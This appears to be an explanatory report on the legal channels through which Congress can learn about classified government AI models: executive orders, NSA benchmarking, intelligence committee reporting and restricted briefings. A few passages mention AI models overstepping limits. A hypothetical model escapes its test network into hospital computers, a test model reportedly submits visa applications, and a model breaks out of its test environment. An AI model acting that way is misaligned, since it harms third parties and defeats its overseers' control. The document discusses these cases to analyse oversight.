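# How Congress Can Learn What Classified Government AI Models Can Do

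## Government-held AI models and how Congress handles secrets

US government agencies test and run frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Some of these are government-held models, meaning that an agency can run or test them under conditions unavailable to the public, such as before release, on a classified network, or with the developer's safeguards removed. Agencies keep some of what they learn from these models secret. Congress writes the laws that bind those agencies and approves their funding, which raises the question of whether legislators could find out what the executive branch's models can do.

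No general law entitles every member of Congress to know what a classified government AI model can do. Congress can learn through several channels, most of them older than the technology: a duty to inform two committees about intelligence, restricted notices to a handful of leaders, briefings on closed programs, and a few reporting duties written with AI in mind. Each channel applies in different circumstances and reaches different people. Whether Congress would learn about a particular model through any of them depends on what the executive branch holds, which part of it is secret, and who is asking.

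### What the executive holds

The main public document is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. In Section 3, which concerns the models themselves, Trump gave three departments 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and "cyber capabilities" here include finding and exploiting software flaws. The same departments must set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model".

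The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) are building the process together. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, makes the decision on each model. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others, but he does not need their agreement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's July guide to the order for legislators, accordingly lists the NSA as lead agency for the benchmarking, which is due by 1 August 2026. As the guide also notes, the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, so the term's meaning depends on the threshold the NSA sets.

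Alongside the tests, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask whether a model still under development passes the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The framework is unpublished, which has caused dispute.

The order provides for 30 days of access before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the 30 days as preceding publication. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offers three days is within the terms. Even the full period is short by congressional standards, and a committee that relied on an annual report would be reading about models that had long since reached the market.

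How voluntary participation is depends on whether a model has been released. Breaking Defense argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, since Trump ordered the NSA to assess models whether or not their makers cooperate. That is a fair reading for a model already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. It is less convincing for an unreleased model, because the NSA cannot run it without the developer's consent, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out. But it also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which other companies would presumably consider when deciding whether to volunteer.

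The order does not contain the word "Congress" and creates no duty to report to it. The closest it comes is a stock clause at the end that preserves the budget director's functions on "legislative proposals". Trump did name one outside audience for the NSA's assessments, AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". An engineer at the company that built a model may therefore learn how it scored when the senators who vote on the NSA's budget have not been told. Existing statutory reporting duties still apply, because agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", but anyone in Congress who wants the results must find a reporting duty outside the order.

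One way Congress learns that a program exists is through a request for new spending, but budget requests reveal little about this work. Agencies must pay for it out of existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, which leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the order, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The Service also could not tell from the order what resources the benchmarking would need.

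The executive branch's access to frontier models extends beyond pre-release testing. On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which the Congressional Research Service summarised in the same guide. He told the national security agencies to work with industry to give their professionals generally access to the most advanced frontier models. This policy covers use of the models, well beyond a month of tests, by far more people than the NSA's evaluators. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers.

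Much of the government's AI use is done openly. America.gov, a public portal for federal services that Trump launched on 29 September, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Legislators can try it themselves. Congress has a harder time learning what a model can do when the government has a different version from the public's, or knows things about the model that the public doesn't.

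### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October a new body has been gathering such knowledge at the centre of the executive. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton to lead it, as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence since 3 August. Whoever holds that office heads the intelligence community, the group of agencies that the National Security Act lists as intelligence elements, among them the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and serves as the President's principal intelligence adviser, as Financial Express explained in *Who is Jay Clayton?*

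The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan (2026) relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

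Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the force, is to design a way for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House readout quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) The force's leaders have already told companies that they will not tolerate late notification, and their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan reported. The force's own findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of these accounts mentions a report to Congress.

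Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, lasted fifteen months before Trump rescinded it. This President or a later one could drop the task force and any reporting practices it develops just as easily.

Clayton has statutory duties to the congressional intelligence committees as Director of National Intelligence, and he also reports to the President as chairman of a White House task force. A company might warn him, as chairman, that a model had broken out of its test environment. It is debatable whether he would then have to pass the warning on to the committees as Director.

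On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which is order number 14434 according to STL.News's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The order mainly changes vocabulary. Agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. The new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, so no reporting duty changes for now.

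Trump also asked his science adviser for draft legislation within 60 days to establish a federal definition of the new term, and for a view on whether it should replace the old term in statute. Business Today quoted the passage in *'AI is like fake news'*; the draft is to go to the President. Reporting duties that Congress has tied to the statutory definition would grow or shrink with it, so legislators who care about those duties have reason to read the draft closely if it reaches Congress.

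### Five things that may be secret

An official deciding what to disclose would split the question of what a model can do into several parts: which models the agency has, how they scored, how the testers arrived at the scores, what the agency uses the models for, and what its lawyers have concluded about those uses. Each of these can be secret while the others are known.

Whether the government has a model is often the easiest thing to learn, because the company that contracted with the government also knows. The protections on that information may be commercial. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which exist largely for the developer's benefit. An official who declines to discuss a model "because of confidentiality" may mean that the information is a trade secret or that it is classified.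 It helps to ask which, because the rules on who may be told differ.

Legislators can learn more from test results, and the results lose value quickly. A finding that a model can break into a certain kind of system is most valuable before release, when there is still time to act. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not set the classification of each result, and the NSA may share results outside the government. Companies' behavior will probably reveal some results anyway. If a company suddenly postpones a launch after a month with the NSA, observers will draw conclusions about what the tests found.

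A test result is hard to interpret without the method behind it. If an official tells a committee that a new model fell below the threshold, the committee has learned little unless it also knows where the threshold lies, how many attempts the testers allowed, whether they had removed the safeguards, and whether they gave the model tools such as the ability to run code. These choices can change scores a great deal. There are still good reasons to keep the method secret. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could infer from them which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But the NSA also chooses the threshold, and a committee that does not know the method cannot tell if the threshold changes.

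How an agency uses a model is a more traditional kind of secret. Intelligence agencies have always protected their sources and methods, and a model that helps to break a code or pick a target is a method. The use can stay hidden even when everything about the model is public. A legislator might know the product, its price and its published test scores without knowing that an agency was using it on intercepted phone calls. Test scores show what a model could do under the testers' conditions, not what an office has actually given it to do, perhaps with data and tools the testers never tried.

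Congress may also lack access to the executive branch's legal opinions. Before an agency does something new, its lawyers decide whether existing law allows it. On hard questions, the Office of Legal Counsel in the Justice Department may give an opinion that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. The opinion may be secret because it contains classified facts, or because the executive claims that legal advice is privileged whether or not it is classified. A committee can read classified material in a secure room, but the executive may still withhold the opinion as privileged. For legislators, this may be the most serious of the five gaps, because an opinion that stretches an old surveillance statute to cover a new AI model changes what the statute means in practice without a vote.

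### Classification, clearance and elected office

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels of classified information based on the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see information at a given level, an official ordinarily has to pass a background investigation, receive a clearance for that level or a higher one, and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

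The official must also be judged to need the particular information for an authorized job, a requirement called "need to know." A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. For the most sensitive material, agencies create compartments, which are bodies of information open only to people they have approved individually, whatever their clearance. Special access programs work in a similar way, with stricter controls than the classification level would normally require. Admission to either is called a read-in. Even people with every clearance the government issues can be unaware that a particular compartment exists.

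The classification system can spread related facts about a model across different levels of secrecy. An agency might treat the fact that it has the model as unclassified, classify the general test report as Secret, and put one page in a compartment because it describes a software flaw that the model found and the NSA would like to exploit. Each decision could be defensible, but the report would look complete to a reader without access to the compartment, even though that page was missing.

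Members of Congress, like the President and federal judges, are eligible to see classified information because of their office, and they do not hold clearances. The Constitution fixes the qualifications for a seat in Congress, and if members had to pass an executive background check, the President's officials could decide which elected representatives were fit to do part of the job. Eligibility does not entitle members to see any particular file. Executive officials apply the need-to-know test to legislators as well, and in practice they look to committee assignments, so a member of the agriculture committee who asks about the NSA's benchmark can expect to be refused.

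Unlike members of Congress, their aides need a background investigation and a security clearance. For access to a compartment, an aide must also be read in. These requirements matter more for AI than for many other secrets because few legislators could question a benchmark's design unaided, and the aide who could do it for them may lack access.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (together, "the intelligence committees") handle most of Congress's secret business. The Senate created its committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations had exposed domestic spying and assassination plots by intelligence agencies. The committees hold most of their hearings behind closed doors, have secure rooms and cleared staff, and write the annual bills that authorize intelligence spending. Other members of Congress rely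 on them heavily. But the work under Executive Order 14409 extends beyond intelligence. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon as well as to the intelligence community, so the armed services committees can also claim jurisdiction over it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which handles the Homeland Security side of the order, is not an intelligence agency.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases will show where the channels of disclosure work and where they fail. Some are closer to real events than others.

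In Case A, a company gives the NSA an unreleased commercial model to test, and the testers find that it can break into well-defended networks with little human help. The company learns the result, but the public does not. This is the most realistic of the four cases, because a written process for such tests exists and the NSA has tested Mythos, an Anthropic model. The law on informing the intelligence committees depends on whether something is an "intelligence activity", and it is unclear whether this test is one. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but evaluating an American company's product looks more like a safety inspection than spying.

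In case B, an intelligence agency uses a model to sort intercepted messages. The agency already collects the messages lawfully, and the committees already know about the program. The model ranks every message and passes the highest-ranked ones to human analysts, who never see the rest. The agency and system are invented, but we would expect this kind of use to follow from Trump's instruction to spread frontier models among national security staff. An official could say in good faith that only the software has changed. A legislator might reply that the model's ranking now determines whose messages a person reads, and might want to know how often it is wrong.

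Case C is a hypothetical covert influence operation. A model runs a set of invented online personas in a foreign country, writes their posts, argues with real people and adjusts its message as opinion shifts. Covert action is government activity to influence conditions abroad in which the American role is meant to stay hidden. The case belongs here because covert action has the most formal disclosure rules of all, beginning with a written determination by the President called a finding. Those rules were written for operations that people plan and conduct. A finding could accurately describe the country and the aim without mentioning that a model was choosing the words and the targets from hour to hour.

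Case D, also hypothetical, takes place in the White House. Staff there use a government-held model, more capable than any on the market, to draft policy options, predict how foreign governments and members of Congress will react, and find ways to win the vote. This might involve no intelligence agency and perhaps no classified facts. The intelligence committees would have no obvious claim to hear about it, and presidents have long resisted inquiries into the advice they receive from their own staff. Of the four cases, this one affects Congress most directly, because legislators would be negotiating with the White House without knowing that its staff were using a model to predict their votes and plan how to win them.

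## The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed

Congress's broadest claim to information about secret programs rests on two sections of the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress added in 1980 and rewrote in 1991. Section 3091 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the President to ensure that the intelligence committees stay "fully and currently informed" of U.S. intelligence activities. Section 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and on the head of every department, agency or other entity "involved in intelligence activities". Congress wrote both sections long before frontier models existed, so whether they cover a model or a test score depends on how officials interpret their very general wording.

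### What officials must report

The phrase "fully and currently informed" comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the original bill. A joint committee of Congress had relied on that wording for more than thirty years to follow the government's nuclear work. The Senate committee took the phrase to create an "affirmative duty", so agency heads have to volunteer information about major policies, directives and activities. This duty is the most useful part of the law for AI because legislators cannot ask about a model they have never heard of.

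The duty covers all intelligence activities, but officials must report in writing on any "significant anticipated intelligence activity" and any significant intelligence failure. Each written report must include a concise statement of the facts and an explanation of why they matter. The law does not define "significant". In 1980 the Senate committee adopted a 1976 test under which an activity is significant if it has policy implications, for example because it is expensive or could affect relations with another country. Carrying out an existing policy from day to day does not count.

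The committee also intended to tell the executive which categories of activity it wanted to hear about in advance. Either committee could do that for AI, for instance by telling the NSA that it considers every evaluation of a covered frontier model significant. The NSA might disagree, but it could not claim that it didn't know the committee's view. Advance notice does not give the committees a veto, because section 3091 lets the executive start an activity without their approval.

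The President must also ensure that the committees are promptly told of any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action. This clause has no exception for sensitive sources. In 1980 the Senate Intelligence Committee expected a report once an agency had confirmed a violation, and it included violations of executive orders and presidential directives as well as statutes. Suppose that a model under test at the NSA escapes its test network and enters a hospital's computers. The NSA's lawyers would have to decide whether the test was an intelligence activity and whether anyone had broken the law, which is hard to decide when nobody told the model to do it. If they answered no to either question, the committees could not count on this clause for a prompt report.

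Either committee can also request "any information or material concerning intelligence activities" that it needs for its work, including, since 2010, the legal basis for an activity. A request is the most likely way to get test scores and methods, because the notices officials volunteer can be very short. Under section 3092, however, officials only have to hand over what is in their own custody or control. If a committee asked the NSA for a test report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it would get the report only if the NSA had a copy. For covert actions, the committees can request material held anywhere in the government.

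*Congressional Notification*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that replaced a 2011 version, sets out the executive's working rules. These rules partly close the gap over secret legal opinions. The general counsel of each intelligence agency must notify the committees in writing of any significant legal interpretation affecting the agency's activities, no later than 30 days after an activity based on it begins. The notice has to summarize the interpretation but need not include the opinion itself, and the general counsel decides which interpretations are significant. If the NSA's lawyers concluded that an old surveillance statute allowed a new use of a model, the committees could learn of it a month after that use began.

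### Two readings of "due regard"

Section 3092 requires officials to inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive intelligence sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The law does not define that last category, and an official could plausibly put much of the work on frontier models into it. For instance, a test of cyber capability may use software flaws that the NSA has found but not disclosed.

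The executive can read the clause as a condition on the duty, which would let officials withhold a matter that is sensitive enough. The words "to the extent consistent with" support this reading, and so does some of the history. The Carter administration helped negotiate the 1980 text and endorsed the Senate committee's report on it. In that report, the committee accepted that "in extremely rare circumstances" officials might decide not to share certain sensitive aspects of operations or collection programs. The executive also argued at the time that the President's constitutional powers might let him withhold advance notice, a claim that does not depend on this clause.

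Congress reads the clause as mostly governing how officials share a secret. They might brief fewer people, or show a document without leaving a copy. The best support for this reading is section 3091, which says that nothing in the Act authorizes withholding information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. The committees are authorized readers by definition, so protecting a secret from unauthorized disclosure is a poor reason for keeping it from them. Congress has also narrowed the clause. The 1980 version protected all classified information and all information about sources and methods, and it had a further qualification for the constitutional duties of both branches that the current section lacks.

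The text favors Congress in this argument, though its own committee conceded that silence is permissible in a small set of cases. Its example was an ally who has a source in the cabinet of the fictional state of Ruritania and insists that only the President and the intelligence director know the source's name. The committee would not ask for the name. But if the information turned out to be a Ruritanian fabrication that harmed the United States, the committee would have "every right" to learn who the source was.

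The same approach would work reasonably well for AI. A model's test score is rarely a source or a method, but an undisclosed software flaw that the model exploited in the test may well be. Officials can usually report the score without revealing the flaw. A committee would have a strong case for requesting scores and a weaker one for demanding a list of flaws, at least until something had gone wrong.

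### Whether a capability is an activity

Both sections apply to "intelligence activities". Section 3091 provides that the term "includes" covert actions and financial intelligence activities, but does not specify what else it covers. Section 3092 does not define the term. An agency with a powerful model could therefore question whether it has anything to report until it uses the model for intelligence work.

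A lawyer for the agency could argue that a capability is something the agency has, not an activity it carries out. Congress has used the two words separately. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, which covers the intelligence community's most restricted programs, requires agency heads to give notice before they transfer a "capability" out of such a program, while the regular briefings describe the program's "activity". ODNI made a similar distinction when it told agencies to report substantial changes in the capabilities of intelligence systems "as a matter of policy" and listed these separately from the significant activities that the Act requires them to report. Another objection is practical, since agencies buy and test software constantly, and a committee that received a notice about every trial would soon stop reading the notices.

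The argument for disclosure can draw on the same directive. ODNI's examples of significant anticipated intelligence activities include some that gather no intelligence, such as an extensive reorganization of an agency or a significant acquisition "of Congressional concern." If a reorganization is an intelligence activity, it is hard to see why a month of testing a frontier model is not. ODNI also listed significant activities that an agency undertakes at the President's specific direction, and Trump ordered the NSA's assessments himself. Congress also asked to hear about activities while they are still anticipated. An agency that licenses a model to search its intercepts already anticipates the search, so waiting until the model is running would be too late to give advance notice.

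For an NSA evaluation, the argument for disclosure is clearly better than the argument against it, since testing is something an agency does. It is also good for a large purchase, given what ODNI wrote about acquisitions. It is weakest where an agency has access to a model, for instance through a general software contract, but has made no plans for it. Even if a committee wins the argument, it may learn little. The NSA could meet the written-notice requirement by stating in one paragraph that it had begun to evaluate frontier models and why this mattered, without giving scores or model names. The committee would then need to request those details.

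Under the directive, the head of each intelligence agency makes the initial decision about what is reportable, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* also notes. The NSA has had its own regulation on notifying Congress for years. According to a staff guide in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, a collection of documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, a proposed activity "may constitute a significant activity" if it met one of several criteria, the first of which concerned its effect on foreign policy. An engineer setting up a benchmark might not think of foreign policy. ODNI did tell agencies to notify the committees when in doubt.

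### Cases A, B and D

In Case A, the NSA finds that an unreleased commercial model can break into well-defended networks. The committees have a good claim to know that the NSA runs such tests, but their claim to this result is less certain, because the NSA's lawyers could describe the test as part of its work on protecting government networks. That description would be hard to defend if NSA staff proposed to use the model against foreign targets. ODNI's list of significant anticipated activities includes deploying new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice, so the NSA should notify the committees before the first such operation. The committees might therefore learn what a model can do if the NSA wants to use it, but not learn about an equally dangerous model that the NSA tested and returned.

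In Case B, where a model ranks intercepted messages for human analysts, the agency is clearly conducting an intelligence activity. The dispute would be over whether the new software is significant. Ranking comes after collection, so the agency could say it has deployed no new collection technique. The committees could reply that the model substantially changes the system's capabilities and may affect the privacy of Americans whose messages are among the intercepts. ODNI asked agencies to report both kinds of change, but only as a matter of policy.

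The committees are still better placed in Case B than in Case A, because they already know about the program and could request the model's error rates, the agency's tests and the legal basis for the change. The agency would need a "due regard" argument to refuse. If the model had been burying important messages for months, the agency might also have to report this as an intelligence failure, because ODNI counted a "potentially pervasive failure" of a collection system as one.

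Case D, in which White House staff use a model to draft policy and plan votes, is mostly outside the duty. Predicting how senators will vote is ordinary politics, even if a model does it unusually well. The law does not exempt the White House by name, however. The President's own duty extends to the intelligence activities of the United States, whoever carries them out, and section 3092 applies to "entities" as well as agencies. Predicting how a foreign government will react is closer to what intelligence analysts do, and a committee could reasonably argue that it is still intelligence analysis when a presidential aide uses a model to do it. The argument would be stronger if the aide had given the model intercepts.

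Another ODNI rule is relevant to Case D. Intelligence agencies must normally hide the names of members of Congress and their staff in reports to the rest of the executive branch, unless they have approval to reveal them. The rule does not apply to information from public sources, or to members' public statements and official acts that show no sign of foreign influence. To predict a vote, a model would probably need speeches and voting records most.

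### Which body holds the model

Section 3092 applies to any agency involved in intelligence activities, so in principle coverage depends more on the work than on which agency does it. ODNI's directive, which sets the working rules, covers only the intelligence community. It requires the NSA to name a senior official to look for reportable matters, write down its procedures and train its staff in them every year. It doesn't require this of NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the White House staff, because they are outside the intelligence community.

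If NIST ran the test in Case A on the same company's model and got the same result, it would have no standing duty to tell the intelligence committees. A committee might argue that NIST was testing on behalf of the NSA, because section 3092 covers activities "carried out for or on behalf of" any agency. It would need evidence of that arrangement, and the testing would still have to count as an intelligence activity. CISA's case is slightly different because it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which has an intelligence office. The Secretary therefore heads a department involved in intelligence activities and owes the committees information about that office's work, but CISA's work on software flaws does not become intelligence just because the two share a department.

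The committees can also learn about classified models from written agreements between agencies. The U.S. Code's *Notification of memoranda of understanding* requires the head of each intelligence agency to give the committees a copy of any agreement with another government body on significant operational activities or policy. If the NSA and NIST agreed in writing to share models or divide up the testing, the committees should receive the document. If the NSA lent a model to the White House, they might also receive a copy of that agreement, depending on whether the loan counted as significant and whether anyone wrote the agreement down. The rule covers only agreements within the government, so it doesn't apply to the NSA's agreements with AI companies.

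The outcome of the 2026 dispute over whether intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, should house AI evaluation would therefore also determine which legislators have a right to hear the results. If the NSA is in charge, two committees can invoke section 3092, but most of what they learn will be classified. If Commerce is in charge, more of the results might be unclassified and open to any member, but the department would have no comparable duty to volunteer them. The Senate Intelligence Committee has leaned towards the NSA. According to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), its bill would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center provide a test-bed for outside researchers, including for testing models before deployment.

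The same bill would put an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, called this "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community". The office would advise the Secretary on foreign spying and would have no part in testing models. It might still help the committees learn about one kind of event at Commerce, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a model from NIST, because its director would be an intelligence employee under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence.

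Section 3092 is hardest to apply to Clayton's task force. Clayton is still Director of National Intelligence when he chairs it at the White House, so he must tell the committees about any intelligence activity he learns of there that they do not know about. But his presence does not make the task force's other work an intelligence activity. When the Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, that would be a safety incident at a private company, and Clayton could fairly say that section 3092 did not require him to report it. He would have a much weaker case if the company's warning concerned a foreign spy service or a model that an intelligence agency was using. If he followed orders from Trump to assign his own intelligence staff to the task force's studies, their work would also begin to resemble the presidentially directed activities on ODNI's list.

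### Section 609 and the meaning of "intelligence"

Under the National Security Act, "intelligence" currently includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence is information about foreign governments, organizations and people, while counterintelligence is work to protect against their spying and sabotage. Section 609 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would replace the word "includes" with "means", so that these two examples become the whole definition. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026.

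Section 609 would not change sections 3091 and 3092. "Intelligence activities" would still include covert actions and financial intelligence activities, so officials could not use the change to stop reporting them. If an intelligence agency does something novel that those sections do not list, a committee can argue today that the term is open-ended and covers it. But under the narrower definition, the agency could reply that an "intelligence activity" must involve intelligence, and that intelligence means only two things.

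Chairman Tom Cotton and four Republican colleagues encouraged that reading in their additional views, printed with the committee's report. They wrote that only foreign intelligence and counterintelligence should count "for the purposes of intelligence activities under Title 50". They wanted to stop intelligence agencies from drifting into domestic affairs, as they believe happened under President Biden. They did not discuss the reporting duty, which depends on the same words. Five senators do not speak for the whole committee, but an executive branch lawyer could cite them to support that reading.

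Case A would be the most exposed to Section 609, because the NSA would be testing an American company's product with no foreign government or person involved. The committees could argue that the test was counterintelligence because its purpose was to protect American networks from foreign hackers, and they may well be right. But they would have to show this, and the NSA would have written most of the documents about the test's purpose. Section 609 would hardly affect Case B, because intercepted foreign messages are foreign intelligence under any definition. In Case D, it would remove the committees' already weak claim to be told about a model that predicts the votes of Congress.

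The change could also weaken the clause on illegal activity. If an intelligence agency used a model to profile Americans who had no foreign connection, the kind of abuse that Cotton and his colleagues want to prevent, an official could claim that the profiling was not intelligence. It would then not be an "illegal intelligence activity" that the President had to report. The committees could reply, with good reason, that Congress wrote the clause to catch agencies that go beyond their powers. They could avoid the argument by adding a sentence to section 3091 defining anything an intelligence agency does as an intelligence activity for reporting purposes. Section 705 of the same bill, which would require advance reports on novel uses of AI, might also fill part of the gap.

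### What follows a breach

Neither section penalizes a failure to inform the committees, and the agency may keep spending money on the activity. In 1980 the Senate Intelligence Committee relied instead on Congress's general powers, noting that Congress could make advance notice a condition of funding and that the new law gave the executive no right to withhold subpoenaed information. It also reported that it had never needed to issue a subpoena in four years of similar arrangements.

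A breach is also hard to establish. ODNI gave agencies 14 days to send a written notice, but the period starts only when the head of the agency or a deputy makes a final determination that the committees should be told, so an agency that never makes one cannot miss the deadline.

When the Senate Intelligence Committee has been dissatisfied, it has tended to add notification requirements. In its August report, the committee complained that it had "historically not received timely notice" when agency heads declassified information about sources and methods, and its bill would require immediate written notice. Cotton and his four colleagues complained that Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, had not notified Congress of any adjustments to intelligence support for Israel. The bill would also require notice of such adjustments. The committee mentioned no penalty in its summary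 of either provision.

Congress enforces notification more firmly for controlled access programs, by making funding depend on it. An agency may not spend National Intelligence Program money on one that it set up after 23 December 2024, or on any new compartment within it, until it has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders. The NSA could run its evaluations of frontier models as an ordinary activity and keep its funding even if it failed to tell the committees, but if it put them into a new controlled access program, it could not lawfully spend that money on them until it had told Congress that the program existed.

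## Notifications limited to eight congressional leaders

The law allows the President, under certain conditions, to report a covert action to eight members of Congress instead of the two full intelligence committees. The eight, known as the Gang of Eight, are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each intelligence committee. Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets the conditions. Officials have also briefed the eight on matters that section 3093 does not cover, and could brief them on a powerful AI model.

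### The finding and what needs one

The President may authorize a covert action only after determining that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must put this determination in a written finding. In an emergency he can decide before the finding is written, as long as someone records the decision at the time and the written finding follows within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorize an action that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

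The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or play a significant part in it, and state whether anyone outside the government and its contractors will do either. No agency may spend money on a covert action until there is a finding, so the finding requirement has a financial sanction that the general duty to inform the committees lacks.

A covert action aims to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, which rules out most of what the NSA does. It also excludes traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, law enforcement and military activities.

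The statute does not define "traditional military activities", but the House and Senate negotiators who settled its text in 1991 described them in a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A US military commander must direct the activity, it must relate to current or anticipated hostilities, and the US role in the overall operation must be apparent or eventually acknowledged publicly, though parts of the operation can stay secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon generally tells the armed services committees about such operations after they have begun, whereas a covert action normally requires advance notice to the intelligence committees. The executive's lawyers can therefore change who in Congress hears about an operation, and when, by changing its legal category.

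### When the President may tell only eight

The President must normally report a finding to both intelligence committees in writing before the operation starts. He may limit the report to the eight leaders, and any other congressional leaders he chooses, if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The law does not define those circumstances, and the decision to limit the report appears to be his alone.

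Congress created this option in 1980, after President Carter had concealed from the committees an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that presidents who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service guide, describes how the Senate sponsors meant the eight to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain any such procedures. In 1991 the negotiators added that presidents should use the option only for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", and should restrict knowledge inside the executive branch just as tightly, but neither expectation is in the statute.

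In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the President, set the rules for restricted briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress passed milder changes from the Senate. The President must now give his reasons for a restriction in writing. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of both committees or explain in writing why access should stay limited. Each explanation starts a new 180-day period, so he can renew the restriction indefinitely. Under the statute these explanations go only to the eight leaders, although the Congressional Research Service described them as going to all committee members.

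Since 2010, the President has had to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it, as far as his reasons for secrecy allow. He must also record which members he told and when. The description may be vague, but it lets members know there is something to ask about. Congress also required written notice of significant changes to a covert action and gave the committees an explicit right to request the action's legal basis.

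If the President tells nobody in advance, the statute requires him to fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The negotiators in 1991 took this to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but claimed a constitutional power to wait longer. Oddly, a president who tells eight leaders beforehand can keep the rest of the committees waiting for years, while one who tells nobody owes both committees a full account soon afterwards.

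### The Gang of Four

The chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees also receive briefings without the party leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, also from 2013, found no basis for this practice in statute or in the committees' rules. The practice is older than the committees, and since 1980 officials have used it mainly for sensitive collection programs, usually in oral briefings.

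Committee leaders have generally accepted this restriction. Bayh recalled that when the President shared information with him but not with the whole committee, "I suggested to Goldwater we keep it to ourselves." (Barry Goldwater was the committee's vice chairman.) On other occasions the two men decided to tell their colleagues. But Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the House committee, complained that under President George W. Bush he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings, and that this left his committee unable to conduct oversight.

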